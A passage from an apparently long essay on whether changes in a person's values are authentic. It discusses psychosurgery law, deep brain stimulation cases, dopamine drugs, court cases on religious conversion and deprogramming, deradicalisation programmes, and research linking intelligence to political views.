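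Both teams tested memory, attention and reasoning, but these tests couldn't show whether patients still cared about the same people or made plans. Employment gives a rough indication, and in Teuber's group the number of people with jobs rose from 15 to 18 after surgery. Mirsky's patients did worse than the comparison group on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes and the player has to stop following the old one. Three people across the two studies had seizures for the first time, and one needed permanent medication. The Commission's report was therefore too generous in saying that none of the patients had significant impairment attributable to the surgery.

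The Commission found that more than half the patients had improved significantly, and recommended regulation rather than a ban. A hospital review board would have to check the surgeon's skill, the patient's suitability, the plans for follow-up and the patient's consent. For prisoners and patients held against their will, a national board would first have to find that the operation had demonstrable benefit, and a court would have to approve it. No surgeon could operate on an adult who objected. One commissioner, the lawyer Patricia King, wanted court approval for voluntary patients living in institutions too, because nobody had shown that they were freer to refuse than those held against their will.

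Annas (1977), in *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, accused a body set up to protect research subjects of promoting a highly experimental procedure. He argued that it could do this only because it had redefined psychosurgery to include operations for pain, which were much less controversial. The pain patients do make Teuber's results look better. But Mirsky's patients were mostly treated for depression or obsessions, and more than half of them did very well.

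The government adopted little of this. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) decided against asking Congress for new powers and proposed to support voluntary regulation of surgeons by professional bodies. The department also planned to ban the surgery on prisoners, children, detained patients and anyone who couldn't consent, but only in programmes it funded, where few if any such operations were taking place.

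### Requiring both consent and approval

England and Wales went further. Section 57 of the UK Parliament's *Mental Health Act 1983* covers any surgical operation that destroys brain tissue or its functioning as a treatment for mental disorder. As the section stood in November 2024, the patient had to consent, and an independent doctor and two non-doctors had to certify that she understood the operation's nature, purpose and likely effects. The doctor also had to certify that the operation was appropriate, after consulting a nurse and another professional involved in her care. The rules also apply to patients who aren't detained.

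The two requirements guard against different mistakes. A desperate patient may agree to an operation that is unlikely to help, and a doctor may recommend one that would make her easier to live with but that she doesn't want. Except for urgent treatment, nobody can consent for a patient who lacks the capacity to do so. This protects people who can't object, but it excludes some of the most severely ill patients from the operation. The UK Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* amended the 1983 Act in December 2025.

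### Prohibition or review

A ban is simpler. Congressman Louis Stokes proposed banning psychosurgery in all federally supported health facilities, arguing that it had no therapeutic value, that nobody could give informed consent to it, and that the authorities could use it against minorities and dissenters. A ban also doesn't depend on a committee's judgement. Both of the Michigan clinic's committees had approved Doe's surgery, and only a lawsuit and newspaper coverage stopped it.

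When a ban prevents a useful operation, hardly anyone notices, because the patient stays ill. Several doctors told the Commission that this was already happening. Of the roughly 600 patients in Valenstein's figures, one was Black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic American. This was evidence against the fear that surgeons were singling out minorities. Jesse Barber, a Black neurosurgeon at Howard University, thought it also showed that opposition to psychosurgery had unjustly kept minority patients from operations that might have helped them. M. Hunter Brown, a surgeon in California, made a similar complaint on behalf of detained patients. Relative to population, surgeons were operating about twice as often in Britain as in the United States, and three times as often in Australia.

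We can't tell from those rates which country was right, and the Commission's studies were too small to show how many Americans had missed out. But the studies make it hard to defend Stokes's claim that psychosurgery never worked. For someone living at home who has tried everything else for a crippling obsession, a review board seems better than a ban, as long as its members are independent and follow up with patients. The case for a ban is stronger when the people offering the operation also control whether the patient goes free. A board can check what such a patient understands, but it can't easily find out whether he would still consent if doing so couldn't help him get released.

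The philosopher Robert Neville questioned why anyone should single out surgery. Psychiatric drugs affect far more people, and he thought psychoanalysis could change a person's character more profoundly. But he accepted that surgery seemed more drastic, since it acts directly on the brain, its results vary more, and the tissue it destroys cannot be restored. Electrodes partly avoid this last problem when doctors can adjust or switch off the current, but the Commission still counted implanting them as psychosurgery.

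### Ultrasound and laws about the mind

Surgeons still destroy small areas of brain tissue to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders*, a medical review, considers a way to do this without opening the skull. The surgeon aims many beams of ultrasound at one point and heats it until the tissue dies, using a scanner to check the target. Surgeons had already used ultrasound to make lesions in ten of Mirsky's patients decades earlier. Avoiding an incision lowers the risk of infection, but the damage is just as permanent, and patients may agree more readily to something that doesn't look like brain surgery. The Commission's definition of psychosurgery included destroying tissue with ultrasound, but section 57 refers to a "surgical operation", and a lawyer could argue about whether a procedure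 without a cut is one.

Newer laws on neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter brain activity, mostly restrict what companies can do with recordings of someone's brain. In 2024, for example, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect. A clinic could obey these laws and still change what a patient cares about. The Michigan judges, by contrast, understood privacy of mind as freedom from interference with a person's thinking.

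In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that covers freedom of thought as well as mental privacy, but it isn't legally binding. Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and to call for special legal protection of brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court relied on the amendment to order the company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. That case concerned data rather than changes to the mind. The amendment leaves it to ordinary legislation to set the conditions for using such technology on people, including when someone may consent to a permanent change.

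## What do people choose when the change can be switched on and off?

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a stimulator in the chest, which sends an adjustable current through them. Doctors use it mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders that drugs no longer control. Nobody is sure how it works. Meier and D'Sa describe one hypothesis, that the current quiets nearby neurons much as destroying them would, but only while the stimulator is on.

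Doctors can ask a patient with a brain stimulator whether the operation was worth it, both with the current on and, some hours later, with it off. They couldn't make this comparison with lobotomy patients, because a lobotomy can't be reversed. It is about the closest thing to an experiment on changed values, but it is imperfect. The electrodes leave scars, years of stimulation may slightly alter the brain, and the patient remembers in one state what happened in the other. Parkinson's disease also gets worse over time, so switching the current off doesn't restore the person who first agreed to the operation.

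### A nursing home or a psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a case that philosophers still argue about. After three years of treatment, brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease made a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When the doctors changed the stimulator's settings, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his movement became so poor that he was bedridden.

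No intermediate stimulation setting left the patient both mentally well and able to move. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, explain that the range of settings that allowed both had narrowed as his disease progressed. In the end he could live either in a nursing home, mentally well but bedridden, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks.

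The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off. He chose to be admitted, so they had him legally committed to the regional psychiatric hospital.

The Dutch doctors relied on the answer he gave in that state because they considered him competent only then. Under the law in England and Wales, which Meier and D'Sa use as their example, competence requires only that a patient can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The doctors therefore didn't have to decide in which state he was his real self.

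His choice is more convincing than the vampires' delight, because the mania can't have made him prefer it. He didn't want to be manic at all, and accepted it only so that he could move. But he didn't answer from a neutral state either, because he was bedridden at the time, experiencing the drawbacks of one option and only remembering those of the other. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon sees no obvious sign that distress had clouded the man's judgement, and argues that even a slightly depressed patient could have understood what he was choosing.

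Other people would choose differently. Glannon mentions Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end, because he wanted to think clearly.

The Dutch patient also gave up the ability to change his mind when he chose the ward, because he couldn't make a valid decision to stop once he was manic. Glannon compares this to an advance directive, in which a person says how doctors should treat her if she develops dementia. But dementia takes away competence gradually and permanently, whereas this man lost his as soon as the stimulator came on and could get it back when it went off. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors should offer to switch it off from time to time and ask him again what he wants. If he had competently refused such interruptions in advance, they should respect that.

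This seems a good arrangement, but it depends on the doctors remembering to do it, since a manic patient may not ask. It also makes him bedridden again each time, so he may keep giving the same answer for the same reason.

Philosophers disagree about what his choice expressed. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) contrasts Glannon, who discusses the choice as a question of autonomy, with Kraemer, who thinks authenticity mattered more to the patient. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative and points out that Kraemer's is based on what one patient said.

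### When both answers count

Competence settled the Dutch case because the patient met the standard in only one of the two states. It doesn't help when someone can decide well in both. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. He suddenly developed a distinct preference for Johnny Cash and didn't tire of the music.

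One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a useful example because the new taste for Johnny Cash did so little harm. If a patient liked the music only when the current was on, he could explain his taste sensibly in either state, and no test of his reasoning would show which taste he ought to keep.

A competent patient's answers about living with the current on may conflict, depending on whether it is on when she is asked. She might want to stay in whichever state she is in, or she might always want the other one, in which case doctors who followed her wishes would have to keep switching her back and forth. The Dutch patient wanted the current on when it was off. We can't tell whether he would have wanted it on in both states or would always have preferred the other one. His doctors couldn't have relied on his answer while he was manic.

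Meier and D'Sa use an invented patient, Ruth, to discuss what to do when a patient's answers conflict. Ruth's stimulator helps her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer. One operation would make her life easier but leave the cancer in place, and a harder one would try to remove it. She is competent with the stimulator on or off. When it is on, she is pessimistic and thinks the harder operation isn't worth the risk and the long recovery, but when it is off, she feels able to face that operation.

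Her doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, since she will probably be in that state when she lives with the result, but the stimulator's settings might change later. The law gives priority to a competent patient's latest decision, which allows her more time to think and to learn about the operations. But she might make that decision on a day when the doctors happen to have switched the stimulator off for tests. Giving priority to her earliest decision would require a new legal rule, and she would have made that decision when she knew least.

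They could also write down Ruth's reasons in one state and show them to her in the other. This would take a lot of time but would probably help her understand why she keeps changing her mind. She might still give different answers in the two states, because she would always be reading the reasons with the current either on or off. A doctor or relative might recognise which answer fitted her life better, but a doctor rarely knows a patient that well, and a relative has preferences too. The remaining possibility is to change the treatments on offer until she would accept the same one in both states. That would be ideal if such a treatment existed and finding it didn't leave her with only one option.

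Meier and D'Sa don't say which method is best, and think it more urgent that doctors start asking in both states. For decisions about Ruth's cancer, asking her in her usual state seems a reasonable default. But that default doesn't help decide whether to continue the stimulation, because that decision determines which state is usual. Being able to reverse the change lets the doctors get a second answer, though they still have to choose which state to ask in, and whoever makes that choice effectively chooses the outcome when the answers differ.

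### How often does stimulation change someone's personality?

Studies of groups of patients have had mixed results. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the scales researchers use to measure such changes, describes a study by Houeto and colleagues in which personality traits improved in 35 per cent of patients and got worse in another 35 per cent. A later study by the same researchers, using a different questionnaire, found no change in personality traits. In a third, by Denheyer and colleagues, scores rose on a scale that covers apathy, disinhibition and problems with planning. All three studies were retrospective, and the patients in the third weren't representative.

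Both of Houeto's results could be right. If 35 patients out of 100 went up ten points on some trait, 35 went down ten points and the rest stayed the same, the average wouldn't change. A study that reported only the average wouldn't show that most patients had changed.

Other evidence suggests that serious problems may be less common than the case reports imply. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, calls the results on psychiatric effects ambiguous, but says large series from experienced centres tend to find milder effects. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, found that depression was the most frequent disorder, affecting 26 of 61 patients. The review counted only patients who had developed a psychiatric disorder, so this figure isn't the rate of depression among everyone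 who receives stimulation. One patient in the review didn't improve when the stimulation stopped, so switching off the current doesn't always reverse its effects.

*Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports interviews with patients and their families, a few of whom described someone who had become more impulsive, irritable, selfish, emotional or withdrawn. One patient said he had been belligerent after the operation and had driven everyone in the hospital crazy. A family caregiver described a man who now cried at films, which he had never done before, and needed fewer people around him. Some changes disappeared within months, but others lasted.

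Relatives who notice a change have usually also watched the patient become ill, so it is hard to know what caused it. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert and colleagues in a dispute about these reports, stresses that Parkinson's disease affects brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgement. The disease and the drugs for it can both change a patient's personality. If a man becomes apathetic a year after his operation, the cause may be the stimulator or the progression of his disease.

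A comparison group helps to separate these causes. The EARLYSTIM trial randomly assigned patients to medical treatment with or without stimulation. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that stimulation reduced both the behavioural side effects of patients' medication and their fluctuations in mood. The patients knew which treatment they were having, which could have influenced what they reported. Switching the current off can also help to identify the cause, since the disease hardly progresses in a few hours. If a patient's new irritability goes away within hours and returns with the current, the stimulation is probably producing it. If it stays, the cause could be the disease, the drugs or a lasting effect of the stimulation.

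Even a real change may not be bad. Leentjens and colleagues think that depends on whether patients experience it as disruptive or liberating. A new personality is a side effect when doctors treat Parkinson's disease to improve movement, but in obsessive-compulsive disorder they are trying to change the patient's thoughts. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes the ethical debate as largely speculative and suggests that personality change may be part of recovery. A woman who no longer spends her mornings checking the gas might have time for things she has always wanted to do.

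But *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* cites Erler and Hope's observation that some people with psychiatric disorders see their symptoms as part of their true selves, while others don't. In anorexia, for example, doctors may be trying to change the value a patient places on being thin. Her approval afterwards would count for more if, before the stimulation began, she had also wanted to stop caring about thinness.

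### Wants that come with a drug

Drugs for Parkinson's disease can also give people new wants. The disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, and doctors prescribe drugs to make up for the loss. Glannon says one group of these drugs, dopamine agonists, can cause addiction and other compulsive behaviour. An entry in the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen lists pathological gambling, compulsive buying and hypersexuality among the effects of dopamine drugs in some patients. Stimulation can allow doctors to lower the dose, but stimulation itself causes the same compulsions in some patients.

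Suppose a retired teacher who has never gambled starts taking such a drug and loses his savings on slot machines. When he stops taking it, he no longer wants to gamble and is appalled at what he did. His attitude to gambling depends on whether he is taking the drug, so we need some reason to side with his later judgment before we can say that the drug made him want something he didn't really want.

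There are two good reasons to favour his judgment off the drug. If he wanted to keep his house and his wife's trust throughout, gambling was a mistake by values he held both on and off the drug. He may also have wished he could stop even while he was gambling. In that case, he thought in both states that he would be better off without the urge, and his judgments differed only on whether to play the next coin. Neither reason would apply if the drug had given him a love of painting that he missed after he stopped taking it.

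Drugs are harder to switch on and off than stimulators. Some leave the body in hours but others take weeks, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Meier and D'Sa suggest asking people both on and off a drug only when it is short-acting, like methylphenidate.

On the other hand, patients have more control over a drug. Leentjens and colleagues point out that a patient can reduce or stop his tablets without asking anyone, while someone with a stimulator largely depends on a doctor to change the settings. That control may not help the teacher if the tablets have also made him reluctant to give up gambling. Before he starts taking them, he could ask his wife to watch their bank account and agree that his doctor should review the dose if money begins to disappear.

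## How have courts and researchers told conversion from coercion?

Nobody can switch off a religious conversion and ask the person again, as doctors can with a brain stimulator. In March 1977, parents in San Francisco asked a judge to put them in charge of their five adult sons and daughters, who had joined the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. The parents described abrupt changes in personality and blamed mind control. All five converts said that no one had coerced them and that they wanted to keep living as they did. One had already left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back.

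Neither the converts' testimony nor their parents' could settle whether there had been coercion. If the church's methods produced sincere belief, the converts would honestly deny having been coerced, whether or not they had been. The parents were judging by the values they had raised their children with, and might have blamed brainwashing for any conversion to such an unfamiliar religion. Courts and researchers have therefore mostly asked how people's beliefs changed, not whether the new beliefs were good.

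### Thought reform

*United States v. Fishman*, a 1990 federal district court decision from Northern California, traces the idea of brainwashing to Edward Hunter, a journalist who wanted to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton made the idea more precise. He interviewed people who had been through Chinese prisons and political re-education, and in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) he listed eight features of groups that practise thought reform. Such a group controls what its members hear and whom they talk to, and stages experiences that seem spontaneous or divinely arranged. It demands purity and makes members confess when they fall short. It treats its doctrine as sacred and teaches a jargon that cuts arguments short. It expects members to accept the doctrine even when their own experience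 contradicts it. It also claims the authority to decide who has a right to exist.

Lifton's list describes a setting, so it can't show that any particular person there has lost the ability to choose. A strict monastery would meet several of the criteria. The psychologist Edgar Schein, whose *Coercive Persuasion* also came out in 1961, applied his model wherever physical, social or psychological forces kept someone from leaving. On that view, college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous all involve some degree of coercive persuasion.

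By the mid-1970s, anxious parents were hearing the much stronger claim that some new religions had techniques hardly anyone could resist or recover from. Unlike with Lifton's list, researchers can test this claim by counting how many people resisted the techniques or recovered from them.

### Who joined and who left

For her study of the Unification Church, the sociologist Eileen Barker insisted on independent funding and a complete list of the church's British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. She also lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that she followed more than 1,000 people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent of them didn't join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book *The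 Making of a Moonie*, reported that 10 per cent of guests joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were still full-time members two years later.

Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found something similar in the United States. After the first two days of a 21-day programme, 71 per cent of the guests dropped out, and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than late dropouts, so joining depended on the guests as well as on what the recruiters did.

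These figures rule out irresistible control, but they show less about the 40 who stayed. Suppose an honest, relaxed weekend would have won 10 lasting members (an invented number) from the same 1,000 guests. Then the church's methods would account for 30 of its 40 members, even though they failed with 96 per cent of the guests. Nobody ran that comparison, so the true share is unknown.

Defenders of the coercion model similarly argue that 4 per cent is a remarkable yield for a short workshop, when only about 1 per cent of the crowd at one of Billy Graham's revival meetings came forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since someone who agrees to a residential workshop is probably more interested than someone in a stadium. The defenders also argue that the church's camp at Boonville in California, where recruiters were more systematic,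 fitted the brainwashing model far better than London did.

Former members add that leaving could be harder than the figures suggest. One recalled that at a workshop in Barrytown, New York, members promised to call a taxi for a recruit who wanted to leave, but never did. When the recruit called one, a backpack went missing and turned up only after there was talk of suing. The recruit left after a week, but a more timid person might have stayed.

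Barker thought that neither total control nor completely free choice was likely to be the whole explanation. Her results fit that view. They are good evidence against the claim that a member will never leave without a rescue, but they can't show that any particular member joined freely.

### Forcing people to change back

Parents who believed that their children would never leave the movement often hired a deprogrammer. Ted Patrick, who coined the term deprogramming in the early 1970s, would seize the convert, shut him in a room and argue against the group for days, often with former members, until the convert renounced it. Some families paid tens of thousands of dollars. According to Barker, converts often went back to the movement more fanatical and no longer trusting their parents, although most would probably have left on their own.

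When deprogramming did work, the result was hard to interpret. A man who denounces his church after strangers have locked him up and argued with him for three days may be thinking clearly again, or they may have worn him down. His captors have controlled whom he talks to, kept him from leaving and pressed him to confess his errors, all of which Lifton would consider warning signs. If the man's earlier praise for the church is suspect because the church may have caused it, his condemnation is also suspect, because his captors may have caused it.

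Dick Anthony, who studied new religions, proposed offering their members voluntary counselling that took no side on the religion. A convert could then weigh his reasons for joining without anyone having decided the answer in advance. But he would have to choose to attend, and worried parents thought he could no longer make that choice.

### What the courts looked for

The parents in San Francisco wanted legal authority to have the converts deprogrammed. Their psychologist testified that the converts' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war who had undergone coercive persuasion. Experts on the other side tested the converts and found nothing wrong with them. The trial judge sided with the parents, saying he could see "the love here of a parent for his child".

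In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Court of Appeal overturned a judge's orders placing adult converts in their parents' custody. The ruling covered only two of the five converts, because the other three had by then recanted and accepted the custody. The appeal judges held that the state could subject adults to treatment against their will only if they were "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. A lower standard, they said, would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". They also thought that a court couldn't ask whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed someone's life without questioning the faith itself.

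This test depends on whether a person can take care of himself, not on what he believes or how he came to believe it. It protects converts from their relatives, but it would also give no help to someone a group had thoroughly manipulated, as long as he was fed and housed.

Two former members of the Unification Church, David Molko and Tracy Leal, brought the next important case. In January 1979, two men at a San Francisco bus stop invited Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night he went with them to Boonville, where lectures, exercise and discussions filled the day and a member of the group went with him even to the bathroom. On his twelfth day someone told him he was with the Unification Church. He was angry, but he stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked more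 than once whether her hosts were "Moonies" and was told the truth only after 22 days. Deprogrammers hired by their parents later abducted them both, and both renounced the church and sued it.

A lower appeals court threw out the suit against the Unification Church. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Constitution Protects Moon Church Recruiting Methods, Court Rules*, it held that no court could inquire into the church's spiritual hold on its members unless the church had used or threatened force. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California disagreed and let a jury hear the claim of fraud.

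The church argued that the deception no longer mattered, because Molko and Leal had learned the church's name before they formally joined. The two answered that by then weeks of indoctrination had left them unable to refuse. The judges didn't decide whether indoctrination could do that. They held only that a church could be liable for using deception to subject people to coercive persuasion without their knowledge or consent. A novice entering a monastery may face equally strong influence, but she knows what she is joining.

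The court treated deception as the wrong, which let it avoid judging anyone's theology but also meant leaving out much of what kept Leal in the church. She said she stayed because she came to believe her family would go to hell if she left. The court called threats of divine punishment protected religious speech, and her claim for false imprisonment failed. It also declined to make missionaries obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone, because having to explain the religion's practices in advance would burden them more than the risk of a lawsuit does.

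Supporters quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of ‘Moonie’ Court Ruling on Mainline Religions* saw the ruling in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity* as a victory for informed consent. Judge Anderson, who dissented in part, thought that what the majority called manipulation was constitutionally protected religious persuasion.

Deception alone also doesn't explain why Leal stayed for another four months after she knew the truth. Her lawyers needed the theory of coercive persuasion to connect the lie at the bus depot with her later choices, and psychologists were divided about that theory.

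### Whether the science was good enough

The psychologist Margaret Singer was the main expert for Molko and Leal. In early 1987 the American Psychological Association (APA) and a group of scholars, including Barker, submitted a brief arguing that Singer's theory was not a meaningful scientific concept. But the APA had already appointed Singer to lead a task force on the same question, so it withdrew its name from the brief to wait for her report.

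The APA then rejected the report for lacking scientific rigour, and added that it didn't have enough information to take a position itself. Its memorandum is dated May 1987, but the judge in *Fishman* later dated the rejection to October 1988. The rejection shows only that the APA didn't think Singer had proved her case, though critics of the coercion model sometimes cite it as a refutation.

In *Fishman*, the judge kept the theory out of court because experts were divided over it. Steven Fishman, who was charged with mail fraud, wanted to argue that the Church of Scientology's influence had contributed to his insanity, and he offered Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe as experts. A scientific theory had to be generally accepted in its field before a jury could hear it, and the judge found an equal number of reputable experts on each side. He wrote that everyone agrees a mugger with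 a knife overcomes his victim's will. But Singer and Ofshe were describing something more like a harmless beggar who somehow leaves people unable to refuse, and there was no agreed way to measure whether that happened. Lifton, whose work had started the debate, had himself written that cults were "not primarily a psychiatric problem".

Force was much easier to prove. In another California case, a jury awarded $32.5 million to Robin George and her mother, who said that the Krishna movement had brainwashed Robin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, the brainwashing claim failed on appeal because Robin needed to show that the Krishnas had physically restrained her.

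Courts held deprogrammers to the same standard. In 1991 the mother of Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State, arranged to have him deprogrammed. Rick Ross and his helpers held him for several days, until he pretended to give in and escaped. In 1995 a federal jury awarded him nearly $5 million against them and the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had put his mother in touch with Ross. An appeals court upheld the judgment. The jury didn't have to decide whether Scott's church was good for him, because his captors had no right to hold him either way. Barker reports that forced deprogramming is now rare in the West.

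### Dissolving a church over its donations

In June 2026 Japan's Supreme Court finalised an order dissolving the Unification Church as a religious corporation. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* reports that all four justices agreed, and that this was the first dissolution order the court had finalised over civil wrongs. Two earlier orders against other groups had followed suspected crimes by their leaders.

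The dissolution case against the Unification Church was about money. The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026) says the church had taken about 20.4 billion yen from victims over some 40 years. Qazinform's *Japan court backs dissolution of Unification Church* puts the number of victims at more than 1,500. The church objected that about 18.6 billion yen of the total came from settlements, in which no court had found it liable. It also said its reforms had removed the danger, but the judges didn't believe the solicitations would stop.

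The church loses its tax privileges, and a liquidator will use its assets to compensate victims, but its followers may go on practising their religion. The Supreme Court therefore described the effect on religious life as only indirect, according to *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon*. A member whose congregation loses its buildings may feel a more direct effect. The court could rely on the financial losses, without having to find that anyone's faith was false or that the church had implanted it.

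### Changing what extremists do or what they think

Governments also try to change people's values through programmes for people convicted of terrorism or thought likely to commit it. Some aim at disengagement (giving up violence) and others at deradicalisation (giving up the beliefs that justified it). A man may leave an armed group because he is tired, newly married or sick of his commander, and still think its cause was worth killing for. Programmes often mix the two aims, offering help finding work and housing alongside mentoring or religious debate.

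A state has a strong case for insisting that a prisoner give up violence, but a weaker one for keeping him locked up until he changes his theology. It also can't easily tell whether he has changed it. Like the detained patient in Michigan who agreed to brain surgery, a prisoner who hopes for release has a reason to say whatever the staff want to hear. Usman Khan took part in deradicalisation programmes in Britain, both in prison and after his release, and killed two people in London in November 2019.

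Neither one terrible case nor a low rate of reoffending shows whether such programmes work. Thomas Renard found in 2020 that fewer than 5 per cent of more than 500 people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium had returned to terrorism. If that is typical, a programme that had no effect could still report that 95 per cent of its participants did not return to terrorism. If 4 per cent would reoffend without a programme and 2 per cent with it, a trial would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few countries have that many convicted terrorists to release.

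There is little research on whether programmes to counter violent radicalisation work. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, looked for studies of programmes that give each person a tailored plan. They found many studies of how staff ran these programmes, but none that met their standards for showing whether the programmes worked. Measuring participants' beliefs can't show this either, because participants can fake their answers, and a sincere change of opinion may not change what someone does.

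### Judging the process

Human rights law protects the freedom to change one's beliefs as well as to keep them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to change one's religion, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids coercion that would impair the freedom to have or adopt one. These rules protect converts from recruiters who would keep them in a group against their will and from parents who would force them to return home.

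Judges have looked at the methods used to convert people. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted of proselytism after he visited a neighbour to discuss religion. The court distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from improper proselytism, such as putting pressure on people in distress. It ruled that Greece had violated the man's freedom of religion by convicting him without showing that he had done anything improper.

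Judging a conversion by its process works well for detecting force and lies about who is recruiting. Outsiders can establish both without an opinion on Moon's theology, and both are wrong even if the convert ends up with admirable beliefs. This approach works badly when the influence is honest and peaceful but very strong. A guest may know whose retreat she is attending and still take on her host's religion during a psychedelic session. Isolation, exhaustion and constant company probably matter in such cases, but no court has found a reliable way to decide how much is too much. A process without force or deception can also produce bad beliefs, as when an honest recruiter persuades someone to hate their neighbours.

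A group's wrongdoing doesn't give others the right to undo a conversion. Suppose Leal had learned about the lie, stayed for twenty years and come to love her life in the church. Removing her by force would repeat the wrong, and she would still have a claim against the church for the deception. Protecting her ability to leave, by letting her see her family, keep some money of her own and go without a fight, would help her more than a verdict on whether her faith was really hers.

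## Would greater intelligence by itself change what a person values?

A person who became much more intelligent might want exactly what she wanted before and only become better at getting it. Or she might arrive at new values without anyone persuading her. By contrast, someone who joins a church has usually spent time with its members, so his family can ask what they did to persuade him.

### Whether better reasoning can change an aim

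David Hume thought that reason helps people satisfy their desires but doesn't create those desires. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On this view, a person who reasons better will choose better ways to achieve her aims and make fewer mistakes about the facts, but reasoning alone won't give her a new aim.

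The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about artificial minds, the orthogonality thesis. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paper clips. The thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't predict whether greater intelligence would change a person's values, because human abilities and wants develop together in the same brain and may affect each other.

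Other people think that understanding more does change what we want. A man who hates his brother for cheating him may stop hating him when he learns that the brother did nothing wrong. Hume could accept this, since the hatred depended on a false belief. A harder case for Hume is a woman who cares about dogs, realises that she has no reason to treat pigs differently, and begins to care about pigs too. But she could also become consistent by caring less about dogs, just as Pettigrew's viewer of reality television could either learn to love Handel or stop wishing he did.

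New abilities can also lead to new aims without any argument, as they did for the saleswoman who came to love wine. A mind that could follow much more complicated music might come to love things that nobody can love now. Hume could be right about reasoning even if greater intelligence can change what people value, because the saleswoman didn't come to love Burgundy by reasoning.

### Bright children and their adult opinions

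Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, studied 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970 whose intelligence had been tested at age ten. At 30, those with higher scores tended to be less racist, more socially liberal, more in favour of women working and more trusting of democratic politics. Their educational qualifications explained part of the link, but occupational class explained none of it.

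Lewis and Bates, in *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*, found that brighter children grew up to be more conservative about economics in two British groups of more than 7,100 people each. So brighter children don't become more left-wing on every issue.

The links are also fairly weak. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and right-wing attitudes. This means that intelligence is associated with only 4 per cent of the variation in those attitudes (the square of the correlation). Results also differ between studies by much more than chance would explain. If intelligence exposed the same moral errors everywhere, we would expect more consistent results.

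Many of the questions don't separate values from beliefs. For example, one asks whether marijuana should be legal, and a person could change her answer just by learning what prohibition costs.

### Siblings and inherited genes

Bright children may be more liberal because they tend to have educated, liberal parents. To help rule this out, Edwards and colleagues compared siblings in more than 300 biological and adoptive families in Minnesota. The siblings took IQ tests at about age 15 and reported their politics at about 32.

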